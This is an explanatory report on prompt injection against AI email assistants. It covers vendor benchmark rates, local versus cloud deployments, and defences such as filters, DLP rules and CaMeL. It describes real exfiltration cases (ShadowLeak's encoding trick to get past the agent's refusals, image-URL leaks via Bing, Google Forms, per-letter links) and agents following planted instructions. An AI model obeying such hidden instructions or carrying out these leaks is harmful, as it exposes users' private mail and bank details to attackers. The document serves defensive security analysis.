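EchoLeak, ReLeak and Permiso's tests show that attacks can work on a real product. AI companies measure how often attacks work by attacking their own models many times, and they publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. Success rates depend heavily on what the testers attack, how many attempts they allow and which safeguards are on.

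In LLMail-Inject, a contest held in late 2024 and early 2025, more than 800 participants wrote emails to a simulated mailbox assistant, trying to make it send a message its user had not requested. They could revise their emails after each failure, as a real attacker could, and some got past the defences. The models used in the contest are now well out of date.

More recent figures come mainly from tests of agents in general. Anthropic uses a benchmark that it developed with the security firm Gray Swan and government institutes in Britain and the United States. According to TechFeed, it contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and control of a computer screen. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had scored almost perfectly. Against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of series of 15 attempts succeeded.

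The table sets this beside results for earlier Claude models. The tests differ, so only the two most recent models are directly comparable.

| Model | What the testers attacked | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Control of a computer screen, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
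| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28-scenario benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28-scenario benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

The Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also reports rates as high as 92% for some competing models. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. A low rate in one setting is therefore weak evidence of a low rate in another, such as a mailbox.

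Much of the protection comes from software around the model. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 as an agent controlling a web browser, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded without the extra safeguards and 0.5% succeeded with them. The share of test environments in which at least one attempt succeeded is a stricter measure and gives a higher number, so a buyer comparing two system cards has to check which measure each one uses.

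OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 reports a test of attacks on connectors, which is more relevant to email than a browser test. OpenAI used attacks it already knew about, though, and an attacker who invents a new one might do better. The card gives a robustness score, where higher is better, so readers can't compare its result directly with Anthropic's.

Attack success rates are clearly falling. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan benchmark, and Opus 5 beat it within weeks. In Anthropic's browser test, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The same article cites OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both can be true, because the test covered only the attacks that the testers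 tried. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1 in September, so the Opus 5 figures are a few months out of date.

### From one assistant to 500

A rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring to one employee. The employer has to consider everyone at once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

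1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The term in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all of them fail, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that at least one works.

Suppose 50 people at the payroll officer's firm have chosen to use the assistant, and an attacker gets one attempt at each. With *p* at 0.5%, the chance of at least one success is about 22%. If the firm then requires all 500 employees to use it, the chance rises to about 92%. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, the figures are about 10% and 63%. To keep the chance below 1% across 500 attempts, the firm would need a rate of about 0.002%, or one success in 50,000 attempts, a hundredth of Opus 5's rate.

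The formula assumes that each assistant's outcome is independent of the others, which is unrealistic when all 500 employees have the same product. Their assistants share a model, filters and usually settings, so an email that fails on one will probably fail on most of the others, and one that works will probably work on many. Results still vary somewhat because employees have different mail and ask different questions, and because models choose their words partly at random.

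The formula overestimates the rates for Opus 4.5. From 4.7% for one attempt, it predicts about 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. This is the pattern to expect if some attacks or scenarios were much harder for the model than others, so that repeated attempts kept failing in the same places.

If every assistant instead responds identically, one email in 200 works on all of them and the rest work on none. An attacker who sends a single untested email to all 500 employees then has a 0.5% chance of success, compared with 92% if the attempts were independent, but a successful email reaches all 500 mailboxes. The average number of assistants that obey is 2.5 in both cases, so identical responses make breaches rarer but much larger. A firm where everyone has the same assistant falls somewhere between these two extremes.

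A careful attacker, however, would test an email before sending it. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant, try messages on their own account until one works, and send the firm only that one. That message could succeed far more often than the average across a benchmark, so the 92% is not a forecast or an upper limit.

The number of attempts, *n*, also differs from the number of employees. An email that no search returns never reaches the model, so an employee who ignores the assistant adds nothing to *n*, while one who keeps asking for inbox summaries, perhaps to meet a quota, may add several. A success in a benchmark means only that the model did what the tester wanted. To steal data from the payroll mailbox, the attacker also needs an outbound channel that the firm or its vendor has left open.

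## Local and cloud assistants: what each protects against

If the payroll officer's firm does not trust a vendor to close every outbound channel, it can run part of the assistant on its own equipment. People call this a local assistant, but "local" can refer to any of three parts of the system, and a firm can run one of them in-house while outside companies run the other two.

### Three questions behind "local"

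If the firm uses Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace, its mail is stored on the provider's servers, whichever assistant reads it. A breach at the provider can expose the mail, and a court can order the provider to hand it over, even if nobody at the firm uses AI.

The agent software is the program that carries out the model's commands. Where it runs determines what else an attacker can reach by hijacking it, such as the files on a laptop, and which network stolen data leaves from.

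Where does the model compute? Whoever runs that computer receives the officer's request and the text of every message retrieved to answer it.

OpenClaw, the agent that Meta and other firms have banned, can use a model on the user's own machine or a cloud service such as Claude. UN University Campus Computing Centre's *The Lobster in the Machine* (2026) explains that OpenClaw's own software runs on the user's machine and keeps its memory there in plain text files. The article says "your data stays where you put it", which is true of the stored files. But if the user has chosen a cloud model, the text of each email the agent reads goes to the company that runs the model.

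### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement for the firm is an assistant built into the mail provider's cloud, such as Copilot in Outlook or Gemini in Gmail. The company that stores the mail also runs the agent software and usually the model. No other company receives the mail unless the provider uses another company's model. However, the assistant creates new records, such as saved chats.

A third-party cloud assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, accesses the mailbox through a connector. The mail stays with Microsoft or Google, but the assistant's provider also receives whatever the assistant retrieves.

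The firm can also put the agent software on the officer's laptop and have it call a cloud model. OpenClaw made this arrangement popular, and AI companies soon offered business versions. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race*, Anthropic released a feature in March 2026 that lets people start tasks from their phones in Claude Cowork, an agent that runs on their computer. Perplexity previewed a similar product for the Mac.

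Finally, the firm can run both the agent and the model on its own machines. This requires an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that anyone can run it. The firm's hardware limits how large a model it can use. For a graphics card with 6 to 8 gigabytes of memory, NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* recommends a model with 4 billion parameters. A card with 24 gigabytes can run a model with 27 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop computer for AI work, can run one with 35 billion.

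The table compares the four arrangements against the same threats.

| Threat | Built into the mail service | Cloud assistant with a connector | Laptop agent, cloud model | Agent and model on the employer's machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach or legal demand at a vendor | Mail provider holds the mailbox and the chats | A second company also holds retrieved text | Model company receives what the agent reads | No AI vendor is involved, but a cloud mail provider still holds the mailbox |
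| Prompt injection | Possible | Possible | Possible, and may reach files and system commands | Possible, often with a less resistant model |
| Malware or theft of the laptop | Exposes what the signed-in user can open | Exposes what the signed-in user can open | Also exposes the agent's memory and stored passwords | Depends on whether the agent is on the laptop or a server |
| Malicious add-ons | Administrator can usually restrict them | Administrator can usually restrict them | User may install them with the agent's full rights | Employer can restrict them but must vet them itself |
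| Slow patching | Vendor fixes every customer's copy, on its own schedule | Vendor fixes every customer's copy, on its own schedule | Each laptop needs the update | Employer must update the agent, model server and machines |
| Employer's view of what happened | Whatever the vendor logs and shares | Whatever the vendor logs and shares | Files and network traffic, if the firm manages the laptop | Whatever the employer chooses to log |

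An employer can receive a legal demand under any of these arrangements. If the firm runs everything itself, it will know about the demand and can contest it, whereas a vendor may sometimes have to comply without telling its customer. But if the firm logs everything its assistant reads, the logs become another copy of payroll mail that a court could request or a burglar could steal.

### Why a local model can still leak

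Running the model locally protects the firm from the AI vendor. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a company that hosts a model can keep the text customers send it. A model on the firm's own computer with no network access cannot send anything to its developer, even if someone has trained it to try.

A mailbox assistant usually has some network access, though. Suppose the firm runs the agent and the model on a server in its own office, and a search returns the fake supplier's message. The model may follow the hidden instruction, just as a cloud model might, and look up employees' bank details. The agent then emails them to the attacker through the firm's ordinary mail service, even though no AI company has seen them.

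Cutting off the model's own network access would not prevent this, because the agent software sends the email. Matsuoka therefore treats the model and the software around it as one system. An agent with too many permissions can do serious harm even if its model has no hidden flaws and is only modestly vulnerable to injected instructions. A malicious model may be harmless if it has no tools.

To prevent exfiltration, the firm has to close all the agent's outbound channels. Even then, a prompt injection can do damage inside the mailbox. In one scenario from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a fake marketing email contains instructions for the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline, although no data have left the firm.

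### ShadowLeak: a leak the employer's network cannot see

In EchoLeak, the stolen details left through the employee's browser, so the firm's network equipment could have recorded the request. In 2025, researchers at the security company Radware found a way to steal mail through ChatGPT without involving the employee's computer. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack on Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends 5 to 30 minutes reading sources before writing a report. The user had connected it to Gmail and allowed it to browse the web.

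The attacker first sent an email that looked like routine correspondence about a restructuring but contained instructions for the agent, which could be hidden from a human reader. Later the user asked the agent, Deep Research, to search the day's mail for information about a process for new employees. The agent read a genuine message from the human resources department, took an employee's name and home address from it, and sent them to a server the attacker controlled by opening a web address that contained them.

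Radware's early attempts failed because the agent refused, or searched for the suspicious address online instead of opening it. The researchers succeeded after getting the model to encode the personal details first, so that the software making the web request received only a string that looked meaningless. The attack then worked every time they repeated it.

The agent's browser ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request never crossed the employer's network. A web filter at the office or monitoring software on the laptop could not have detected it, and nothing unusual appeared on the user's screen. Two of the three ReLeak attacks on Copilot also sent data from the vendor's side.

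Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The researchers demonstrated the attack only through Gmail but argue that it would also have worked through other connectors, such as Outlook and SharePoint. Radware was recruiting testers for a product that protects agents, so it had a commercial interest in the finding.

Running the agent software on the firm's own server would have helped here. The same web request would have had to pass through the firm's network, where a list of approved sites could have blocked it and a log could have recorded it. This would be true even with a cloud model, because the agent software makes the request. However, the firm would have to set up the list and the log itself, and a rule about websites would not stop an agent from sending stolen data by email.

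### OpenClaw: broad rights on a laptop

OpenClaw's main program, called the gateway, runs all the time and connects the user's chat apps, the agent's tools and the model. By default, OpenClaw runs through a checklist every 30 minutes to see whether anything needs doing. It can read email and files, control a browser and run system commands. A hijacked connector can expose the payroll officer's mailbox, but a hijacked OpenClaw could also expose the salary spreadsheets on the laptop.

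A Cisco employee who tried OpenClaw in early 2026 wanted to give the agent tasks through Apple's messaging app. This required access to the entire disk, which the employee compared to "granting a master key", so they began with less sensitive tasks. They also ran OpenClaw from a separate account without administrator rights, blocked connections from other machines and turned on its sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent's tools. With those limits, the employee found the agent useful, particularly for summarising a five-hour video.

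Kaspersky's *OpenClaw threats* lists weaknesses that have little to do with the model:

- OpenClaw did not require a login by default, so a badly configured copy could accept commands from the internet.
- A flaw rated 8.8 out of 10 let an attacker take over the gateway if the agent visited a malicious website or the user clicked a malicious link.
- The agent stored passwords and access keys in plain text, and criminals added its folders to the lists their data-stealing malware searches.
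- Hundreds of the add-ons in its public directory, called skills, contained malware.

The project fixed the gateway flaw in version 2026.1.29, but each user had to install that version. It also arranged for new skills to be scanned automatically, though its developers acknowledge that scanning will miss some harmful ones. The United Nations University's computing centre says 135,000 copies were exposed to the internet in early 2026, but gives no source for the figure.

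Better settings cannot remove every risk. OpenClaw saves notes from its tasks to guide later ones, so Kaspersky warns that a single successful prompt injection can keep affecting its behaviour. An employer also has trouble seeing what OpenClaw does when an employee runs it on a personal computer and connects it to a work mailbox. Kaspersky, which sells security software, advises firms to offer an approved alternative instead of banning all AI tools.

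### Do smaller models resist injection less well?

A model that fits on the firm's own hardware is usually smaller than the leading cloud models. *Prompt injection*, part of OpenClaw's documentation, advises against using smaller or older models for agents with tools or for inboxes that receive untrusted mail. A payroll mailbox receives such mail. Measurements from 2026 mostly support the advice, but a model's size does not reliably predict how well it resists prompt injection.

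The largest gap appears in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026), which tested models on turning industrial documents, such as suppliers' quotes and safety sheets, into structured records. Three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters followed between 84% and 90% of the injected instructions, compared with 56% for GPT-4o and 11% for a Claude Sonnet model. These figures overstate the danger for a firm buying hardware today, because the open models belong to an older generation and half of the attacks were added directly to the user's prompt, which the sender of an email cannot do.

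*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that a fixed set of attacks succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% against Claude Haiku 5.5. The Qwen model is from the same family that NVIDIA recommends for the DGX Spark, and Haiku is a cloud model from Anthropic's cheapest tier. An attacker who adapts to the model could succeed more often against either.

Most models ignore the cruder attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) tested 13 models on summarising real web pages that contained injections, using 100 injections in total. Small open models followed the injected instruction in 4.2% of trials, medium ones in 0.6%, large ones in 1.2% and closed models in 0.6%. The closed models also pointed out the injection in a quarter of trials, compared with about one in twenty for the small models.

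In other tests, size made no consistent difference. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that work by typing commands. Attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time against a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, which often treated the injected instruction as a necessary step in the user's task. Relying on a model to be too weak to carry out an attack is also poor protection. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, completed only 17.5% of its ordinary tasks, yet attacks on it succeeded 29.9% of the time.

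The agent software mattered too. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks with the same models but in the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22% worked again. A firm therefore has to test the combination of model and agent software it plans to use.

An open-weight model can also be very large. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three open-weight models, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3, with leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The two groups differed little on standard injection attacks. On subtler attacks, which asked for a mostly correct answer with one harmful or false detail, neither group was consistently better. The study also included a 70-billion-parameter open model trained specifically to resist injection. Standard attacks succeeded against it 3.2% of the time, but those asking for a false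 detail succeeded 36.7% of the time.

In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, a model's family and training also predicted its resistance to attack better than its general ability did. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Open-weight models generally did worse than those from Anthropic and OpenAI, but the worst result was for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is available only in the cloud. Attacks on it succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model.

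A firm that replaces a leading cloud model with one small enough to run on a laptop will probably make prompt injection easier. It can reduce the added risk by running a larger open-weight model on a server, but this costs more.

Running an open-weight model creates two further problems. First, an attacker can download the same model and practise on it indefinitely without a vendor noticing. Second, a stranger's email could imitate the special markers that show a model where the system's text ends and the user's begins. According to OpenClaw, some self-hosted model servers mistake these characters in an email for real markers, so the stranger's text could pass as the system's or the assistant's. OpenClaw removes the characters from outside material before it reaches the model. OpenAI and Anthropic do their own filtering, but a firm that builds its own system has to remember to add it.

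### A shared model server at the United Nations University

*Multi-User OpenClaw* (2026), by the UN University Campus Computing Centre, describes the university's system, which gives each user a separate OpenClaw workspace. The default models run locally, on the centre's own Apple computers, but the workspaces run on rented cloud machines.

OpenClaw needed the extra layer because it was not built for sharing. Its security guidance is written for one trusted operator per gateway and warns against using a single gateway to separate people who may be hostile to one another. In an ordinary shared installation, one employee could see another's conversations and access keys. The centre gives each user their own storage and runs 93 automated tests to check the separation.

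The workspaces also address some of the laptop's risks. The agent can open only files the user has uploaded and contact only approved outside services. An administrator can see and suspend workspaces from one screen. The system has 300 to 400 registered users, most of them inactive at any given time, and the rented machines cost less than $450 a month.

Users can weaken these protections without an administrator's approval by adding an access key for a cloud model or a messaging service such as Slack. With a cloud model, the user's text goes to an outside company again, and a messaging service gives the agent another way to send data out.

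A local model may change little, as the centre's one email example shows. A small cloud program monitors a Gmail inbox and forwards messages on chosen topics to Slack. The user sets the topics by talking to the agent, which can then shut down while the forwarding continues. The mail passes through Google, the cloud program and Slack, even if the agent's model runs on the university's hardware.

This is the centre's own account of its system. Its automated tests check that one user's data cannot leak to another, but they don't show whether a hostile email can steer an agent. The centre says it has added protection against prompt injection when the agent browses the web, but it publishes no success rates.

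### Two hard cases

Suppose the payroll officer's firm runs the agent and model in its office but keeps its mail in Microsoft 365, so the assistant is local in two of the three senses. Unlike a connector to ChatGPT or Claude, this setup doesn't send payroll mail to an additional company. The advantage over Copilot is much smaller, because Microsoft stores the mail either way and could still lose it in a breach or have to surrender it to a court. The office server also needs credentials to open the mailboxes. If the firm gives it organisation-wide access for convenience, anyone who breaks into the server can read the mail of all 500 employees.

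Some cloud AI services are designed to isolate users' data while the model processes it, so that the operator's own staff should be unable to read it. Apple introduced one, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and Google announced another, Private AI Compute, in 2025. Before sending anything, the user's device checks a cryptographic proof of which software the server is running, a step called attestation. The server is meant to delete the request once it has answered.

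The model still runs in the cloud, but the disclosure risk is closer to that of a local model. If the design works as promised, a burglar or a court would find nothing readable on the operator's servers. But the firm has to trust the hardware's maker and the people who inspect the software, and researchers with physical access to machines have defeated the protections on some processors built for this purpose. The protection also covers only the part of the system that runs on this hardware, and the mailbox may still be on an ordinary server.

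Attestation proves which program is running, but not whether the email it reads is safe to act on. The fake supplier's hidden line would still reach the model with the rest of the officer's mail, and an agent with permission to send email could still send out the bank details. The theft might also be harder to investigate, because an operator that cannot read the requests has no record of their contents to share. The employer would need to keep its own log of what the agent retrieved and sent.

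## Technical limits on the assistant and what they cost

The model may follow instructions hidden in an email from a fake supplier, wherever it runs. The firm therefore has to decide what the assistant may read and do, but most limits make the assistant less useful.

### Three conditions for theft

An outsider can steal mail through an assistant only if the assistant can access private data, reads text written by outsiders and can send data out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advised users never to combine these three capabilities. An assistant that reads only public web pages has no private data to steal, and one that cannot send data out cannot pass mail to an attacker.

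A connected mailbox gives the assistant access to private data and exposes it to untrusted content, and the mailbox connector may also give it a way to send data out. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tests attacks on a simulated email assistant. The attacker gets in through the tools that read the inbox and takes data out through the tools that send, reply to and forward email.

In October 2025 Meta proposed the Agents Rule of Two, a broader version of Willison's conditions. It expands the condition about sending data out to include any ability to change things, and it allows an unsupervised agent to have at most two of the three properties. Meta's conditions cover an assistant that hides a message about a contract deadline, but Willison's do not, because the assistant sends nothing out.

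A firm can also reduce the private data the assistant can access. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules block forbidden uses of labelled or sensitive material, and Microsoft offers one that stops Copilot from using the content of emails with a chosen sensitivity label. The rule covers only emails that were sent since the start of 2025 and that someone has labelled. In early 2026, a fault let Copilot summarise some labelled emails anyway. The payroll officer's job is largely handling private data, so it is more practical to limit the assistant's exposure to outsiders' text and the ways it can send data out.

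### Filtering hostile mail before delivery

In July 2026 Microsoft began previewing a filter for prompt injections in Defender for Office 365, its email security product. It is on by default for customers with the Plan 2 licence. All other mail arrives as usual, so the filter causes little disruption unless it quarantines a genuine message, and administrators can report such mistakes or make exceptions.

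Microsoft's notice to customers (2026) gives no detection rate for Defender's filter for hostile email prompts. The filter checks incoming email but not files, Teams messages or web pages, as Collab365's *Defender blocks hostile email prompts before Copilot sees them* points out. A shared payroll address probably needs its own licence, according to Office 365 IT Pros.

Tests of similar filters show that they can stop a fixed attack but miss versions rewritten to get past them. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on AI agents with tools for tasks such as banking and messaging. They compared a fixed attack with one that a language model rewrote over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. PIGuard, a program trained to detect injections, stopped every fixed attack on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28% of the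 time. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, they succeeded 4.6% of the time. Current models would probably resist more of the attacks the filter missed.

PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also reduced the agents' success at ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agents needed. Both filters check text after the agents retrieve it, so these figures don't apply to Defender. But Defender's designers also have to choose between missing attacks and blocking useful mail.

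The user's request also made a large difference. Rewritten attacks got past PIGuard 17% of the time when the user had specified the action and its details, and 54% when the user had left the action to the retrieved text. "Do what the auditors ask for in this morning's message" is a request of the second kind. A malicious instruction in that message can pass as another of the auditors' requests, so it doesn't have to look like a command to an AI.

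Willison is suspicious of filters sold as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying. If a filter had an independent 5% chance of missing each message, an attacker who sent 20 versions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A filter is still worth having against crude attacks, but a firm can't rely on it alone to protect bank details.

### Barring the assistant from outside mail

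Microsoft is also previewing a DLP rule that keeps Copilot from using any email from outside the firm. General release is due in late January 2027. The rule compares the sender's domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, with the firm's own domains, so it does not depend on detecting an attack.

Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test of a data loss prevention (DLP) rule on a message from Google about payments. The user could still read the message in the inbox, but Copilot could not find it. The rule also applies to mail that arrived before the administrator turned it on, so the same question may get a different answer afterward. Mail from a sister company counts as external if that company has its own Microsoft 365 system, even when the two companies have formally linked their systems.

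This rule would have kept the fake supplier's message from reaching Copilot. It would also have excluded mail from the auditors, the real suppliers, the tax authority and any employee who wrote from a private address. The officer's summary of the morning's mail would have omitted many of the messages that needed a reply.

The rule would have much smaller drawbacks in a department that deals mainly with colleagues. Office 365 IT Pros suggest limiting it to likely targets, such as executives, but an earlier version of Microsoft's documentation excluded the kind of grouping they recommend. A firm should therefore test such a grouping before relying on it.

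Attacks from inside the firm, like the warehouse supervisor's, still get through. A supplier's message that a colleague forwards would presumably count as internal too.

### Closing outbound channels

A request for an image or web page can carry stolen data in its address, as EchoLeak showed. Vendors often respond by limiting the assistant to a list of trusted domains. This protection fails if a trusted site will forward data to an outsider.

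Superhuman, an email program with a built-in assistant, allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, where anyone can create a form and read what other people submit. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the security company PromptArmor, explains how an unopened email could make the assistant submit other messages to an attacker's form when the user asked for a summary of recent mail. A single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday night in December 2025, and Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday. The findings became public on 12 January 2026.

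Copilot's list of trusted domains included Bing. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how a click on a link to a genuine Microsoft site made Copilot search the mailbox and put what it found into an image address, which Bing passed on to the attacker's server. Copilot's safeguard against such images took effect only once the answer was complete, after the browser had already requested the image. Microsoft fixed this flaw, but ReLeak used Bing again later that year.

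Data can also leak through a vendor's own services. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that PromptArmor got Claude Cowork, which could connect to Anthropic's domain, to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. A list of allowed domains limits which companies' sites the assistant can reach, but the attacker may be a customer of one of those companies.

Some vendors check the whole web address instead. Google and OpenAI let their assistants open an address automatically only if it is already in a public search index, which would not contain an address newly made up to carry someone's bank details. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* recommends this approach but warns that small amounts of data can still leak. A researcher got around a comparable rule in Claude's web tool with a site that had a separate link for each letter. Claude revealed the user's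 name by following the links that spelled it. Anthropic has since fixed this flaw.

ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode goes further by switching off some features that connect to outside services. Web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no request reaches a live site, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. The company considers the mode unnecessary for most users. Willison welcomed it because it does not depend on an AI system's judgment, but he inferred from it that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker. The mode would have little effect on most of the officer's payroll work, though a question about this year's tax thresholds might bring up an old page.

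Other limits work against accidents but not attacks. A Microsoft data loss prevention (DLP) rule stops Copilot from searching the web when the user's request contains sensitive data, such as a card number, but it checks only the text the user types. If an email contained a hidden instruction to find a bank account number in the mailbox and search the web for it, the rule would not apply.

### Removing the right to send

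The simplest way to stop an assistant from emailing bank details to a stranger is to withhold its permission to send. Google's Gmail connector for outside agents works this way, as does Claude's Outlook connector by default. The firm also has to withhold the permission that covers automatic replies.

The officer can still ask for a draft and send it personally, so telling the printer that the invoice has arrived takes one more click. The limit is a bigger problem for jobs that run when nobody is at the screen, such as a confirmation due at six in the morning.

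Limits on sending email do not replace restrictions on web addresses, because Superhuman's assistant leaked mail without sending any. An assistant that can email only its own user can still leak data. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Copilot Cowork, which could email its user without approval. Those emails could contain images that sent data to an attacker when the user opened the message.

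A firm that wants to keep automatic sending can check messages before they are sent. *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (2026) tested this on 149 email tasks, including versions in which someone used a plausible request to press for more private detail than they were entitled to. A checker combined with Gemma, a small open-weight model from Google, reduced leaks while still letting the agent do a usable share of the work.

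*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) covers more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke, while ordinary code that checked the model's answers before delivery let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The attackers were after a few known secrets. A payroll system could similarly hold back any message containing an employee's account number, but code that recognises a description of someone's illness is much harder to write. An attacker might also defeat a simple search by having the details encoded first, as in ShadowLeak.

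### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an assistant into a model that plans and a model that reads untrusted text. CaMeL, a design Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds a record of where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor, describes how the parts fit together. Suppose the officer types "summarise this morning's mail and tell the printer we have received the invoice".

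1. The planning model sees this request but none of the mail. It writes a short program that fetches the day's messages, has them summarised, looks up the printer's address and sends a confirmation.
2. The reading model receives the messages. It has no tools and can only return a result, such as the text of the summary.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels each result with its source and the people who may see it.
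4. Before using any tool, the software checks those labels against the firm's rules.

The supplier's hidden line reaches only the reading model, which cannot look up bank details or send email, but the line could still make the summary false. An attacker might try to replace the printer's address instead of adding a step. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that the label check is meant to block this.

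On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents that use tools, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also needed nearly three times as much text processing. Later tests found larger losses of ordinary work. Ma and colleagues judged CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also caused the largest such loss on four of five models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports an average drop of 21.6 percentage points in completed tasks across five models, and 13.4 points for the two strongest.

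Much of this loss occurs because the planning model writes the program before any email has been read. It cannot plan the steps for "do what the auditors ask for" because those steps are in the auditors' message. CaMeL blocks both this request and the attack because text from an email would determine the assistant's actions.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL can fail when one agent passes text to another. They applied CaMeL to each of three agents, one that searched a database, one that sent messages and one that coordinated the other two. They planted an instruction in the database and asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The coordinating agent included the planted text in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address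 as well.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed slightly fewer tasks than CaMeL on each agent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the attacks were too weak to show how much protection the design adds for that model.

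Other successors put stricter limits on particular steps. *SPA* (2026), for example, requires the reading model to answer in a fixed format. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that most systems of this kind still tolerate leaking at least one bit of information per run, such as a yes-or-no fact that an outsider could infer from whether a task finished.

The payroll officer's employer cannot add CaMeL to Copilot, because CaMeL requires rebuilding the agent. Narisetty and colleagues describe an alternative, Progent, which can check an existing agent's tool calls against fixed rules.

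### Fixed limits and layered defence

Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind Embrace The Red, argues that firms should rely on limits to what the assistant can do. Copilot has access to private data and reads untrusted content by default, and no fix guarantees that a model will ignore an injection, so the outbound channel is the only part that a firm or vendor can realistically control. The assistant can't use a permission it doesn't have, however cleverly an attacker words the email.

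Vendors favour several layers of defence. Microsoft (2025) combines measures that mark untrusted text, tools that detect attacks, and limits on the damage, including user consent and fixed blocks on known ways of stealing data. Unlike Rehberger's approach, a filter may catch an injection that would falsify a summary without using any outbound channel. Vendors and Rehberger still agree on a good deal, since Microsoft also uses fixed limits and acknowledges in its documentation that agents running on users' own machines "can't reliably separate trusted content from hidden instructions". They disagree mainly over how much protection a firm should expect from detection and training.

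Attackers who adapt to a defence have repeatedly broken the layers that depend on a model's judgment. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined twelve published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. According to Narisetty and colleagues, attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Both models and attackers have improved since then. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested models against 16 cooperating AI agents, which had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant model tested, resisted the attacks in 87 scenarios after 150 attempts and in 66 after all 320. Three leading open-weight models resisted them in one scenario each. When older Gemini models ran the attack, Argon resisted it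 in all 100 scenarios over 150 attempts, so a model that looks safe today may become less safe as attackers get better models.

The researchers had turned off Gemini's other product defences, and the attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request. A model might be more suspicious of an instruction to send out bank details. The result is still evidence against relying on the model alone, and Kurakin and colleagues recommend several layers of defence.

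Anthropic has published a more favourable result for its coding agent. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against the newest Claude models with an automated safety check running. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Even if the attempts were independent, 720 failures would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. The test also covered coding rather than email.

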